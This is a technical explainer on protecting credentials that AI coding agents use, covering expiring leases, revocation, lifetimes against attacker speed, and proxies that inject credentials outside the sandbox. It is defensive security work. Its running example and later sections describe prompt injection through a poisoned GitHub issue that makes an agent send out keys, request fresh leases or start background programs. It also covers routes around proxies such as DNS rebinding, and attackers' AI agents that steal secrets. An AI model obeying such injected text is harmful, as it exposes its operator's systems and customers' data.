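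An agent that isn't given a refresh token loses access when its access token expires, which can interrupt a long task until the user logs in again. Under the Model Context Protocol, client programs must not assume that they will receive a refresh token. In the protocol's July 2026 version, the Agentic AI Foundation clarified how clients can request one, because agents' tasks can run for a long time.

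### Ending a credential early

Google can't cancel a service account token, so a company that discovers a theft has to either wait for the token to expire or remove the account's permissions. Removing the permissions also stops every other program that uses the account.

AWS can't cancel temporary keys, but it checks their permissions at every request, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can make the keys useless by changing those permissions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that denies every session of a role that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. If 20 agents share the role, all 20 lose access and need new keys. AWS's command-line tool can prolong the loss of access because it caches the old keys until they expire, unless the user clears the cache.

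An administrator can instead block a single session by its identifier, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes, although the change may take a few minutes to take effect. This works well only if the company gave each agent's session a different name beforehand.

According to GitHub, the request to revoke an installation token revokes whichever token the sender authenticated with. The company running the agent can therefore revoke a leaked token this way only if it still has a copy. The program that runs the agent should keep a copy outside the sandbox, and it can also revoke the token when the task finishes.

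Microsoft may extend an access token's lifetime to between 24 and 28 hours where both the client and the service support continuous access evaluation, which revokes the token almost immediately after certain events, such as an administrator disabling the account or a user changing the password. The longer lifetime reduces the number of token requests, and the fast revocation works well when an employee leaves the company. A prompt injection doesn't cause either of those events, so somebody has to notice the theft before the token is revoked. Until then, a token that lasts a day gives the thief far more time than one that lasts an hour.

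### Fetching a credential at the start, per task or per call

A program can fetch one credential when it starts and keep renewing it. This needs the fewest requests, but all the agent's tasks that day share the credential. An injection in a morning task can expose access that only an afternoon task needs.

Fetching a credential for each task lets a company match the credential to the task and revoke it when the task ends. HashiCorp built a demonstration application in which employees query a database in ordinary English. Each chat session gets its own database user, which expires after five minutes. GitGuardian also prefers per-task tokens to tokens that an agent uses for everything. It suggests lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for agents that work with a user and 15 to 60 minutes for background jobs. For jobs that run for hours, it recommends a separate, narrower credential for each stage. GitGuardian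 offers these figures as general good practice, without measurements to support them.

Fetching per call means that a program requests a new credential for each operation. In Lynch and Panchal's design, a tool server does this for each database query and returns only the results to the agent. The tool server holds the password, so the agent can't read it. If a command inside the sandbox fetched the password instead, an injected agent could read it and request another whenever the attacker wanted. Fetching per call from inside the sandbox is therefore much weaker than having a proxy outside the sandbox add the credential to each request.

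### Leased passwords inside the sandbox

Once Vault delivers a leased password to the sandbox, the agent's commands can read it as easily as a static one. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, they can also read any stored secret that a company puts into the agent's environment.

Suppose the company in the running example replaces its two static credentials with a one-hour database lease and a one-hour GitHub installation token, and delivers both as environment variables. At minute 30, the injected agent still sends both to the attacker. The attacker's copies will expire, but until then the attacker can download customers' records, even if the database role is read-only and prevents deleting them.

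### Secrets that exist only during setup

Some tasks need a credential only at the beginning, to download private code or packages. The operator can then remove the credential before the model starts, so the agent cannot leak it.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run tasks in a container on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a user can give the container a private value either as an environment variable, which lasts for the whole task, or as a secret, which only the setup script can use. The setup script has internet access and installs what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets before the agent phase, in which the model reads files and runs commands. Internet access is off by default in that phase, though the user can turn it on.

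This rules out any task that requires the agent itself to log in to something. It can't run tests against a live database that requires a password, call a paid API, deploy the program it has written, or download a private package it discovers it needs halfway through. In the running example, the agent couldn't query the production database. It could still fix the code, because Codex shows the user the changed files at the end and the user can open a pull request.

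Users who need more than this are tempted to get around the restriction. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a developer considered having the setup script copy the secrets into the agent's environment, but recognised that this seemed equivalent to using ordinary environment variables, only harder. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, by contrast, lets users pass secrets to the agent itself for access to private resources, according to GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*. This makes more tasks possible but exposes those secrets to prompt injection.

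A setup script can also leave a copy of a secret behind by accident. In another forum thread, *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user describes a script that adds a GitHub token to Git's global settings to download private code. Git saves these settings in a file, so the token stays in the container after OpenAI removes the original secret, unless the script deletes it. Codex keeps a container's state for up to 12 hours to speed up later tasks, and on business plans everyone with access to the environment shares that state. A forgotten token could therefore appear in a colleague's session. Using a token that expires after an hour avoids most of this risk.

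### What short lifetimes cost

Halving a credential's lifetime doubles how often it has to be issued or renewed. A program that renews one hour-long lease to cover the two-hour session needs only a few requests to Vault. If the agent instead fetches a new password for each of 200 database queries, spread evenly over the session, Vault has to create and delete 200 database users. The number of users that exist at once is the rate of issue multiplied by the lease lifetime, so about 100 with one-hour leases and about 8 with five-minute leases. The program can revoke each lease as soon as its query finishes, but that adds 200 requests.

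Each new user also needs a new database connection, because a program can't reuse a connection that belongs to a different user. PostgreSQL allows 100 connections by default. Lynch and Panchal list the extra connections as a drawback of their design but don't measure them.

Some services also limit how many credentials can exist. Google allows ten keys per service account, according to the security company enclaive, so if each agent needs its own key, an eleventh agent needs another account. Google doesn't cap the number of access tokens, but a vault can't revoke them.

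Large issuers such as Microsoft and GitHub have had to adapt to the load of issuing short-lived tokens. Microsoft warns that shorter lifetimes reduce performance because clients have to replace their tokens more often. It varies the default lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes so that clients don't all request new tokens at the same time each hour, according to Microsoft documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*. In April 2026, GitHub began changing the format of its installation tokens so that it could issue them faster under heavy load. The new tokens are about 520 characters long instead of 40, and GitHub (2026) warned that programs expecting the old length may not handle them correctly.

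An expiring credential works only while the service that issues it is working. On 23 May 2026, a faulty caching component at GitHub caused errors with installation tokens for just over 13 hours. An average of 2.3% of authentication requests failed, peaking at about 5.4%, according to GitHub's *Intermittent errors with app installation token authentication* (2026). Even a failure rate this low could affect many tasks. If failures were independent, an agent that made 50 such requests at the average rate would have had a 69% chance of at least one failure. An agent would usually have recovered by retrying the failed request.

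A company that runs its own vault has to keep it available. A program that renews a one-hour lease every 30 minutes can keep working through any vault outage of up to 30 minutes. If it renews a five-minute lease halfway through, it can only count on lasting two and a half minutes. Very short leases therefore require a vault with backup servers and people on call to repair it.

A software build that takes 90 minutes can't finish on a 60-minute token unless something replaces the token before it expires. The developer grossag (2024) found this when long builds began failing to download code after an hour, and a reply on GitHub confirmed that the token's lifetime could not be extended. The program has to request a new token and pass it to whatever is still running, which is awkward if the running process received the old one in an environment variable. GitGuardian warns that a failed refresh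 in the middle of a job can leave data half written, and that an agent may then repeat actions it has already taken.

Many tokens carry an expiry time that the receiving service compares with its own clock. If that clock is four minutes fast, a ten-minute token lasts only six minutes. Services often allow for this by accepting tokens slightly past their expiry. Microsoft adds five minutes to the lifetime of SAML tokens, which are used for single sign-on, so a token set to last ten minutes works for 15. Five extra minutes hardly matter for a token that lasts a day, but they limit the benefit of setting very short lifetimes.

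### Services that offer only static keys

Many outside services issue API keys that never expire and don't offer temporary ones. A company can keep such a key in a vault and control who receives it, but the vault can't make the service reject the key an hour later. If the agent prints the key, the attacker has a credential that doesn't expire.

Databases are easier, because Vault can change an existing user's password on a schedule, using what it calls a static role. Static roles are the only option for just one of the 15 database types that HashiCorp lists, Redis ElastiCache, a database service on AWS. Everyone who requests the credential between two changes gets the same password, so agents can't be told apart in the logs, and a stolen copy works until the next change, which can be almost seven days away on a weekly schedule.

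GitGuardian recommends treating each remaining static key as an exception with a named owner, narrow permissions and regular reviews. It sells tools for finding such keys, so it has an interest in this advice, but its explanation of why they persist is plausible. Developers find temporary credentials harder to test on their own computers and harder to debug, so a static key created to meet a deadline often stays in use after launch.

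## How much a short lifetime reduces the harm

Short lifetimes cost a company some effort and reliability, but they leave a thief less time to use a stolen credential. The following formula gives that time:

usable time = max(0, min(expiry, revocation) − first use)

*Expiry* is when the credential's lifetime runs out. *Revocation* is when someone makes the service reject the credential, which may never happen. The thief's access ends at whichever comes first. A static credential has no expiry, so only revocation can end access. *First use* is when the thief first tries the copy, which can be seconds or months after the agent leaked it. If the credential has already stopped working by then, the subtraction gives a negative number, and the formula returns zero.

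In the running example, the attacker first uses the credentials at minute 35. The attacker then has 71 hours and 55 minutes to use static credentials, but only 25 minutes to use a 60-minute lease issued at minute 0, a reduction of more than 99%.

The 25 minutes depend partly on when the agent happened to read the poisoned issue. If it had read the issue at minute 1, the attacker would have had 54 minutes. At minute 56, the lease would have expired before the attacker tried it. Suppose a program replaces each lease the moment it expires, and the theft is equally likely at any time. Call the lifetime *L* and the delay between theft and first use *d*, with *d* shorter than *L*. The attacker can use the lease only if it has more than *d* left when stolen, which happens in a fraction (*L* − *d*)/*L* of thefts. In those cases the attacker has an average of (*L* − *d*)/2 to use it. The average over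 all thefts is therefore (*L* − *d*)²/(2*L*). For a 60-minute lease and a five-minute delay, that is also about 25 minutes.

### When the agent can get new leases

These figures assume the attacker gets one copy. But the attacker can also use the poisoned issue to tell the agent to request new leases and send each one out, or to start a background program that does this. If the requests continue until the session ends at minute 120, the last lease expires at minute 180. The attacker then has a working copy for 145 minutes, from minute 35 to minute 180, which is almost six times as long as with a single copy.

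Revoking every lease when the session ends cuts the attacker's access from 145 minutes to 85. Those 85 minutes run from the attacker's first use of a credential to the end of the session, and would be the same with any lease lifetime long enough that the attacker always has a valid credential during that time.

| Credential in the running example | Stops working | Usable time |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 72 hours 30 minutes | 71 hours 55 minutes |
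| One 60-minute lease | 60 minutes | 25 minutes |
| New 60-minute leases until the session ends | 180 minutes | 145 minutes |
| The same, with every lease revoked at the end | 120 minutes | 85 minutes |

An attacker who can keep getting new leases has access from first use until one lease lifetime after the compromise ends. A long compromise can therefore outweigh a short lifetime. Suppose an agent works for eight hours with five-minute leases, and the attacker's first use again comes at minute 35. The attacker has 450 minutes of access, about three times as long as in the two-hour session, even though each lease lasts a twelfth as long.

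In November 2026, an attacker published two tampered releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code copied stored credentials and also tried to request new tokens from Azure and, in the later release, from GitHub's build service. The security company StepSecurity could not confirm that either service issued tokens. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder said that a build system that can request tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing stored passwords is an incomplete response. StepSecurity added that replacing passwords doesn't cancel tokens already issued.

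This attack used a malicious package rather than prompt injection, but an injected agent could make the same requests. Some injections end after a single command, and the agent returns to its task. In others, the attacker's instructions stay in the model's context, or a program they started keeps running. A company that finds a leak usually can't tell which happened until it reads the transcript and checks the sandbox, so it should first end the session and revoke its leases.

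### How fast attackers use what they steal

The five-minute delay in the running example favors the company, because attackers can use a stolen key much sooner. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports an experiment in which decoy servers offered bait AWS credentials. The bait keys gave access to nothing valuable and raised an alarm when used. Over six days, six rented machines stole 53 of the keys. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to use the key to run the cheapest model on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models.

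The table shows how this speed affects the usable time. The averages for a single copy come from the formula above. The last column uses the running example's session, with first use at minute 35 and no revocation at the end.

| Lifetime | One copy, first used after 5 minutes | One copy, first used after 10 seconds | New copies until the session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | None | 2 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
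| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 8 hours | 3 hours 55 minutes | 4 hours | 9 hours 25 minutes |

If a thief takes ten seconds to use a stolen credential, only a lifetime of a few seconds would reliably make the copy useless. A five-minute lifetime still leaves the thief about two minutes on average, and a program can send thousands of requests in that time.

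Attackers can also do a lot soon after they log in. ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a company's defences, was published in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks. Its AI agents plan and carry out a break-in once a person has set the goal. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), which GitGuardian wrote and Help Net Security published, describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in early November. An agent searched public GitHub repositories, found a client secret (the password an application uses to log in to Microsoft Entra), and logged in as that application. Five minutes after starting the search, it began copying data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for secrets. Some of its requests had failed because they used the wrong API version, but the agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

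Five minutes was the time in a single observed case, not an average, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026). It is also not certain which tool the attacker used. GitGuardian's article places the intrusion in an ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general. The timing matters for credential lifetimes either way.

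Other intrusions took longer. Google's investigators saw attackers go from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, took just under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case from the security company Barracuda in which an attacker started with an unused cloud key and compromised about ten cloud accounts in the 44 hours before anyone noticed.

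These timings start at different events. The honeypot figure starts at the theft, as in the formula. Microsoft's five minutes start when the agent began searching GitHub, and the client secret was already public by then. If that secret had expired an hour after it was issued, the agent would probably have found a useless string, however fast it worked. An attacker who steals a credential by prompt injection gets it as soon as the hijacked agent sends it, so it is probably still valid, whereas an old copy may no longer work.

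### Copies that attackers find later

The security company Dragos measured what can happen to credentials in a model's context. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, its researchers, led by HD Moore, sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing bait links and credentials from July to November 2026. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, they sent each secret only once, to a single provider. So if someone used a secret, the researchers knew which prompt it came from.

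Attackers appear to have broken into at least three companies that host AI models. In the worst case, they took a couple of hundred AWS keys, a small number compared with the prompts sent. They tested some of the keys within hours, then made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They looked for stored files and more secrets, tried to switch on AI models, and created their own user accounts to keep their access.

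"Within hours" is too vague to show how many of these keys a 60-minute lifetime would have made useless, but that limit would have made a clear difference to the later activity. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July and that people were still using planted keys and links in November. Someone in China opened one link 24 days after the researchers had sent it, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*. Some of the visits came from the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory, so not everyone who opened a link was a thief. But each visit shows that the text of a prompt was still in circulation, and a real credential in that prompt would have been too.

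The hosting companies didn't know about the thefts until Dragos told them, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. Before then, they could not have warned a customer whose agent had printed a password into its context, so the customer had no particular reason to revoke the password. An expiring password would have stopped working even if the customer hadn't revoked it.

Stored transcripts carry the same risk for longer. The thief who downloaded customers' prompts from Together AI got samples from June and July, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*. The transcripts that let an attacker into Cursor's internal tools were mostly from the year before. One-hour tokens in either collection would have expired long before anyone read them, unless someone copied a transcript within an hour of the agent writing it.

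Old copies of code are just as easy to search. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in the configuration files, past versions and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository, then gave an ARTEX agent access to it. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security review. The agent also recovered an AWS key from the history that had been in only one version of the repository before it was removed. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery.

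Copies of a credential can spread to places its owner never chose. Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, searched the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. It found 11,908 secrets that still worked, according to ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found*. Website developers had put them in the code of public pages.

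For copies like these, almost any expiry is enough. After 24 days, an eight-hour token is as useless as a five-minute one. The benefit comes from replacing static credentials with expiring ones, and shortening the lifetime from an hour to a few minutes adds very little.

Most of the damage from a stolen key can come long after the thief first tries it. In June 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub. Attackers began trying it within minutes but didn't use it heavily until about 40 days later, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts to AI models in two days, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. A key that expired after an hour would have prevented those 75,000 prompts, though not the first attempts.

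### How long leaked static secrets keep working

The running example assumes that the company revokes its static credentials within 72 hours of the leak. Many owners take far longer. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. If owners revoked them at a steady rate, they revoked at most about 14% of the remaining secrets each year.

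The 64% is a share of secrets that worked when GitGuardian first tested them, not the chance that a newly leaked credential is valid. Only 17% of the credentials GitGuardian found in Claude Code's settings files worked when it detected them. The 2022 group also excludes credentials that owners revoked before GitGuardian's first test, so it overstates how slowly owners respond on average. Some of the surviving secrets may not give access to anything important. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, although its finding is consistent with individual cases.

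Krebs on Security (2025) reported that a leaked key still worked nearly two months after its owner received a warning. In mid-May 2026, someone used secrets stolen from Microsoft's build system to publish malicious Python packages. Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, and the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 of its GitHub repositories, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

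Sometimes the owner of a stolen credential doesn't notice the theft. Thieves used API keys stolen from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to run up about $600,000 of AI usage, and METR didn't notice for weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR wasn't paying for its usage, so it received no bill that would have revealed the theft, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the keys at the time. The attacker reportedly got a key by interacting with an AI agent, according to *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits*, a summary by the security vendor GajShield. If that is right, the theft closely resembled the one in the running example, except that METR took weeks to respond instead of three days.

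The number of leaked secrets is also growing. GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new ones in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026). More than 1.2 million of them were for AI services, an increase of 81%. These are counts of leaks, not thefts. But an agent can search four-year-old commits as easily as new ones, so as attackers use more agents, they become more likely to find a static key that nobody has revoked.

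### Is a short lifetime enough?

Paulsen recommends that any credential in a build environment expire within an hour, and GitGuardian suggests similar or shorter lifetimes for agents. The best argument for making this the baseline for every agent is that expiry doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. To revoke a credential, somebody has to discover the leak, identify the credential and work out which programs will fail without it. METR took weeks to discover its leak. If the token had lasted only an hour, it would have stopped working for the thief within that time even if METR had never noticed the theft.

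The argument for short lifetimes applies even to agents that seem harmless, because people rarely know in advance which transcript or log an attacker will read. An agent that only checks documentation may print a token that someone finds a year later.

However, expiry doesn't change what a credential permits while it works, or stop a hijacked agent from using it during the session. An attacker can do a lot in a short time. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intrusion that Microsoft traced to a group it calls Storm-3168. The attacker controlled two accounts that belonged to programs, and used one to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of the targeted storage accounts were lost. At that rate, a thief with the 25 minutes from the running example could make more than 350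 attempts.

The Storm-3168 attacker used short-lived access tokens. A far shorter lifetime would have helped only if the attacker had been unable to request new ones. The account's permissions mattered more, because its broad roles allowed the attacker to manage storage and databases. Locks and deletion protections on some of the resources limited the damage.

In this case, a client secret for one of the two accounts had appeared in a public GitHub issue. Microsoft couldn't confirm that the attacker used it to get in, but if so, an expiry date on the secret might have prevented the intrusion.

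Broad permissions can also let a thief get around expiry by creating new credentials. The people who stole Dragos's bait keys tried this by adding their own AWS users. Storm-0940 did it in an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which supplies software to companies that manage other companies' computers. The group used stolen application credentials to log in to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts and added new secrets that would not expire until 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. In one customer's account, an application also gave itself the highest administrator role.

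A token that works for ten minutes but can create an administrator account may give a thief access for years. The usable-time formula doesn't count that access, because it covers only the original credential and its replacements. Before relying on a short lifetime, a company has to remove the permission to create users, keys and secrets, which a coding agent rarely needs.

A company can use both approaches. After the Storm-3168 intrusion, Microsoft advised using fewer long-lived secrets and giving programs narrower permissions. The disagreement matters when a company has limited time and must decide what to do next. If its agents still hold static keys, replacing them with credentials that last an hour removes most of the risk from old copies, without anyone having to find those copies. If the credentials already expire within an hour, narrowing permissions will usually reduce the harm more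 than shortening the lifetime further.

If the production database in the running example holds 2 gigabytes of customer records and the attacker can download 10 megabytes per second, copying all of it takes less than three and a half minutes, so shortening the lease from 60 minutes to 15 would often still leave enough time. If the database role could read only the two or three tables that the developer's task required, neither the hijacked agent nor a thief with a copy of the password could read the others.

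## Adding the credential to each request outside the sandbox

An agent that holds a narrow, short-lived credential can still leak it, and an attacker can use it while it remains valid. A company can avoid this by keeping the credential out of the sandbox. It routes all the sandbox's outgoing traffic through an egress proxy, a server outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to each request that needs it. This method, called per-call injection, lets the agent's commands use a GitHub token but not read it, so malicious instructions in a GitHub issue can't make them reveal it.

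### One GitHub request, step by step

Suppose an operator stores a GitHub token in the proxy's settings and allows its use only in requests to api.github.com. Inside the sandbox, the variable GITHUB_TOKEN holds a placeholder, a random string that GitHub would reject. The agent runs a command that queries GitHub for the account the token belongs to.

1. The command reads the placeholder from the variable and puts it in the request's `Authorization` header, as it would with a real token.
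2. Another variable, HTTPS_PROXY, directs the command to the proxy. The command asks the proxy for a connection to api.github.com.
3. The proxy checks api.github.com against an allowlist, the list of destinations that the sandbox may contact.
4. The proxy creates a certificate for api.github.com and presents it to the command. The command accepts it because the operator has set the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate authority (CA), which signed the certificate. The command now has an encrypted connection to the proxy rather than to GitHub, so the proxy can read the request.
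5. The proxy finds the placeholder, confirms that the token may go to this host, and puts the real token in its place.
6. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub, sends the request, and passes the reply back to the command.

Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes almost the same sequence for requests from the sandbox of the company's agent, Hermes, to AI model providers. *Secrets*, by the sandbox rental company Daytona, recommends this GitHub request as a test. A 200 status means the proxy inserted the token, because GitHub would have answered a request containing the placeholder with 401.

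The proxy can insert a credential into an HTTPS request only by terminating TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses. This means decrypting the traffic at the proxy and then encrypting it again. Without TLS termination, the proxy relays encrypted data and sees little more than the hostname, so it can refuse a connection but can't change a request.

The operator also has to block every other route out of the sandbox. When a program opens a connection, the operating system gets only an IP address and a port number. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that downloading a package therefore looks the same as sending stolen data to an attacker. AgentBouncer refuses every connection except those to its proxy and those that stay inside the development environment. The proxy can then allow or refuse each request based on its method, address and content. A command that got around the proxy would have only the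 placeholder, so it couldn't leak the GitHub token, but it could send other data, such as source code, to any server.

### Sending the placeholder to an attacker

If a poisoned issue tells the agent to send GITHUB_TOKEN to attacker.example, the agent can send only the placeholder. Nous Research's proxy refuses any host that isn't on its allowlist and returns an error before any data leaves the machine. Daytona's proxy forwards the request with the placeholder unchanged, so the attacker receives a string that no service accepts.

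*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a tool that runs agents in small virtual machines and applies a stricter rule. In traffic that its proxy can read, the tool allows the placeholder only in the right header of a request to the right host. It blocks and records any other attempt to send it. Ordinary programs rarely have a reason to send a GitHub token anywhere else, so a recorded attempt is good evidence that someone has hijacked the agent.

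Tracekit Box also searches for the real token, because a proxy protects only its own copy and the agent could read another copy in a project's .env file. Before starting the sandbox, Tracekit Box refuses project files that contain the token's value. Later, it blocks requests that contain the value, even in an encoded form such as Base64.

A hostname check is vulnerable to DNS rebinding. An attacker who controls a hostname on the allowlist can make it point to a harmless address when the proxy checks it, and to an internal address, such as that of the cloud metadata service, when the proxy connects. Tracekit Box prevents this by connecting to the same address it checked. Nous Research's proxy refuses internal addresses when it connects.

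### Replacing a placeholder or adding a header

Daytona, Deno and Claude Code all use placeholders. Anthropic calls the Claude Code feature masking, and each session gets a new placeholder. Three other companies that run sandboxes, Vercel, Cloudflare and E2B, give the sandbox no credential at all. The agent's code sends a request without one, and the proxy adds a header containing the credential.

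| | Replacing a placeholder | Adding a header |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Deno, Daytona, Claude Code | Vercel, Cloudflare, E2B |
| What the sandbox holds | A worthless string | Nothing |
| Tools that won't start without a token | Work as usual | Need a dummy value |
| Which requests get the credential | Those that contain the placeholder | All that match the operator's rule |
| Two credentials for the same host | The program chooses by sending one placeholder or the other | The operator's rules have to choose |

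The proxy can replace only the placeholders it finds. Daytona's proxy looks only in the headers of HTTPS requests, so it doesn't work with services that expect the key in the request body or the web address. It also misses encoded placeholders, except in HTTP Basic authentication, where a program joins a username and password and encodes them in Base64. The proxy decodes the pair, replaces the placeholder and encodes the result again. Git usually logs in to GitHub this way over HTTPS, so without this step an agent could call GitHub's API but not push code.

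Adding a header avoids the search. With Vercel, the operator writes a rule that sets a header for a domain, and the proxy overwrites any header of the same name that the sandbox sent. An injected agent therefore can't log in to that service with an attacker's key. A disadvantage is that the proxy also adds the company's credential to requests that don't need it. If the rule covers all of GitHub, a library that fetches a public file from GitHub does so with the company's token.

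Rules can be narrower than a whole domain. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that Vercel's proxy can also match a request's path, method, query or headers before it adds the credential. The agent's code could then submit results to one address without being able to read anything else from the same service. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that runs the operator's own code on each request. In one example, the code refuses anything except GET requests, which normally only read data. Such rules limit misuse of a credential as well as theft, and they are valuable when a service issues only broad credentials, because the proxy can narrow what the agent does with them.

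Both methods make it easier to replace a credential, because the value in the sandbox doesn't have to change. Daytona's proxy starts using a new value within 30 seconds, and E2B's looks up the current value for every request. Cloudflare's proxy also uses a new value immediately, according to *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*. A long build that uses a one-hour token doesn't have to fail when the token expires if something outside the sandbox keeps giving the proxy new tokens.

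Operators can also change the rules during a session. Vercel suggests using a rule that adds a GitHub credential to requests while the sandbox downloads code, then removing the rule before untrusted code runs. This resembles the setup-only secrets in Codex, except that the credential never enters the sandbox, so a setup script can't leave a copy behind.

When E2B's proxy can't find a secret, for example because someone misspelled its name, it forwards the request without the header. The credential doesn't leak, but the operator sees only a login error from the destination and has to work out the cause.

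### Why AWS requests need a new signature

Swapping a placeholder works for a bearer token, but AWS uses signing keys. A program that calls AWS sends a key identifier and a signature, which it calculates roughly like this:

signature = HMAC(signing key, summary of the request)

HMAC combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The program derives the signing key from its secret key, the date, the AWS region and the service. It then uses HMAC to sign a summary of the request, which covers the method, path, chosen headers and usually a fingerprint of the body. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the codes differ.

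If the sandbox holds a placeholder instead of the secret key, the program calculates an invalid signature. The proxy has to sign the request again with the real key. It can't just swap the key in for the placeholder, because the placeholder isn't in the request.

Claude Code's proxy can re-sign AWS requests if the user masks both the key identifier and the secret key. The AWS program signs the request with the placeholder secret and includes the placeholder identifier. The proxy detects that identifier, calculates a new signature with the real keys, and forwards the request. If the user masks only the secret key, the request has a real identifier and an invalid signature. The proxy finds no placeholder, so it leaves the signature unchanged and AWS rejects the request.

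According to Anthropic, the proxy can't recompute the signatures in three kinds of AWS request:

- **Streaming uploads**, in which a program sends a large file in pieces and may sign each piece separately.
- **Presigned URLs**, which are links with the signature built in, so that anyone who has the link can use it until it expires.
- **SigV4A requests**, which use a public-key signature instead of HMAC.

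By default, the proxy refuses these requests when they are signed with a masked key. The user can have the proxy forward them instead, but only to let the program receive AWS's own error message, according to Anthropic's *settings reference*. The request fails either way, and the real key stays outside the sandbox.

Presigned URLs don't work if the agent signs them with a placeholder key, which is inconvenient for some programs but prevents one kind of theft. With the real keys, a prompt-injected agent could create a link to a private file and send it to an attacker, who could open it without having the keys.

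Nous Research's proxy doesn't re-sign AWS requests, so a Hermes sandbox that uses AWS has to hold the real keys. A sandbox that uses Google Cloud service-account files has to hold those too, because programs use them to obtain their own access tokens. The setup program warns about these credentials but still starts the proxy. An operator who misses the warning could think every credential is outside the sandbox when the most powerful ones are still inside.

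### A test with 16 probes

Kenney and colleagues tested whether a proxy works as product documentation describes. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside the sandbox of their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault. Each experiment used one connector, which is a stored credential and the host that may receive it. One connector was for GitHub and the other for FRED, an online source of economic data.

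From inside the sandbox, their code looked for credentials in environment variables, in the process's environment file and in 12 places where programs commonly store them. It also tried the AWS and Google metadata services, three echo services, which return a copy of whatever they receive, and APIs unrelated to the credential. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

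| What the probes tested | Probes | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy adds the credential only for the right host | 5 | 5 |
| Environment variables hold no credential | 2 | 2 |
| Files hold no credential | 2 | 2 |
| Other hosts don't receive the credential | 2 | 2 |
| The code can't see the credential in its own requests | 2 | 2 |
| The metadata services are out of reach | 2 | 2 |
| An authorised request works | 1 | 1 |

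The authorised request was the positive control. The code requested the current user from GitHub without supplying a token, and GitHub returned an authenticated identity, so something outside the code must have added the token. The requests to echo services and unrelated APIs were negative controls. The echo services returned no authorisation header, and OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error even while the GitHub connector was active. The experiment needed both kinds of control because a sandbox with no network access would have passed every negative control, while a proxy that sent the token to every host would have passed the positive one.

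Echo services can mislead a tester. Daytona's proxy replaces the secret with its placeholder in every response, so an echo service that received the secret appears to have received the placeholder. Such a replacement wouldn't explain Kenney and colleagues' result, because they searched for the header itself as well as for text that looked like a token.

The FRED connector didn't work. FRED requires the key as a parameter in the web address, but the connector was configured to send it in an authorisation header, and FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. All 16 probes passed even though one of the two connectors was broken, because the researchers scored functionality separately from security. The failure also weakens the tests that used this connector. Without a successful FRED request, the researchers can't tell whether the proxy withheld the key only from other hosts or never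 added it to any request. The GitHub results are better evidence because they include a request that worked.

Sixteen probes of one product, run by employees of the company that makes it, can't show how often such products fail. The probes also didn't cover DNS rebinding or redirects. Omitting redirects is important because a service can redirect a request to another host, which receives the credential if the proxy follows the redirect and keeps the header.

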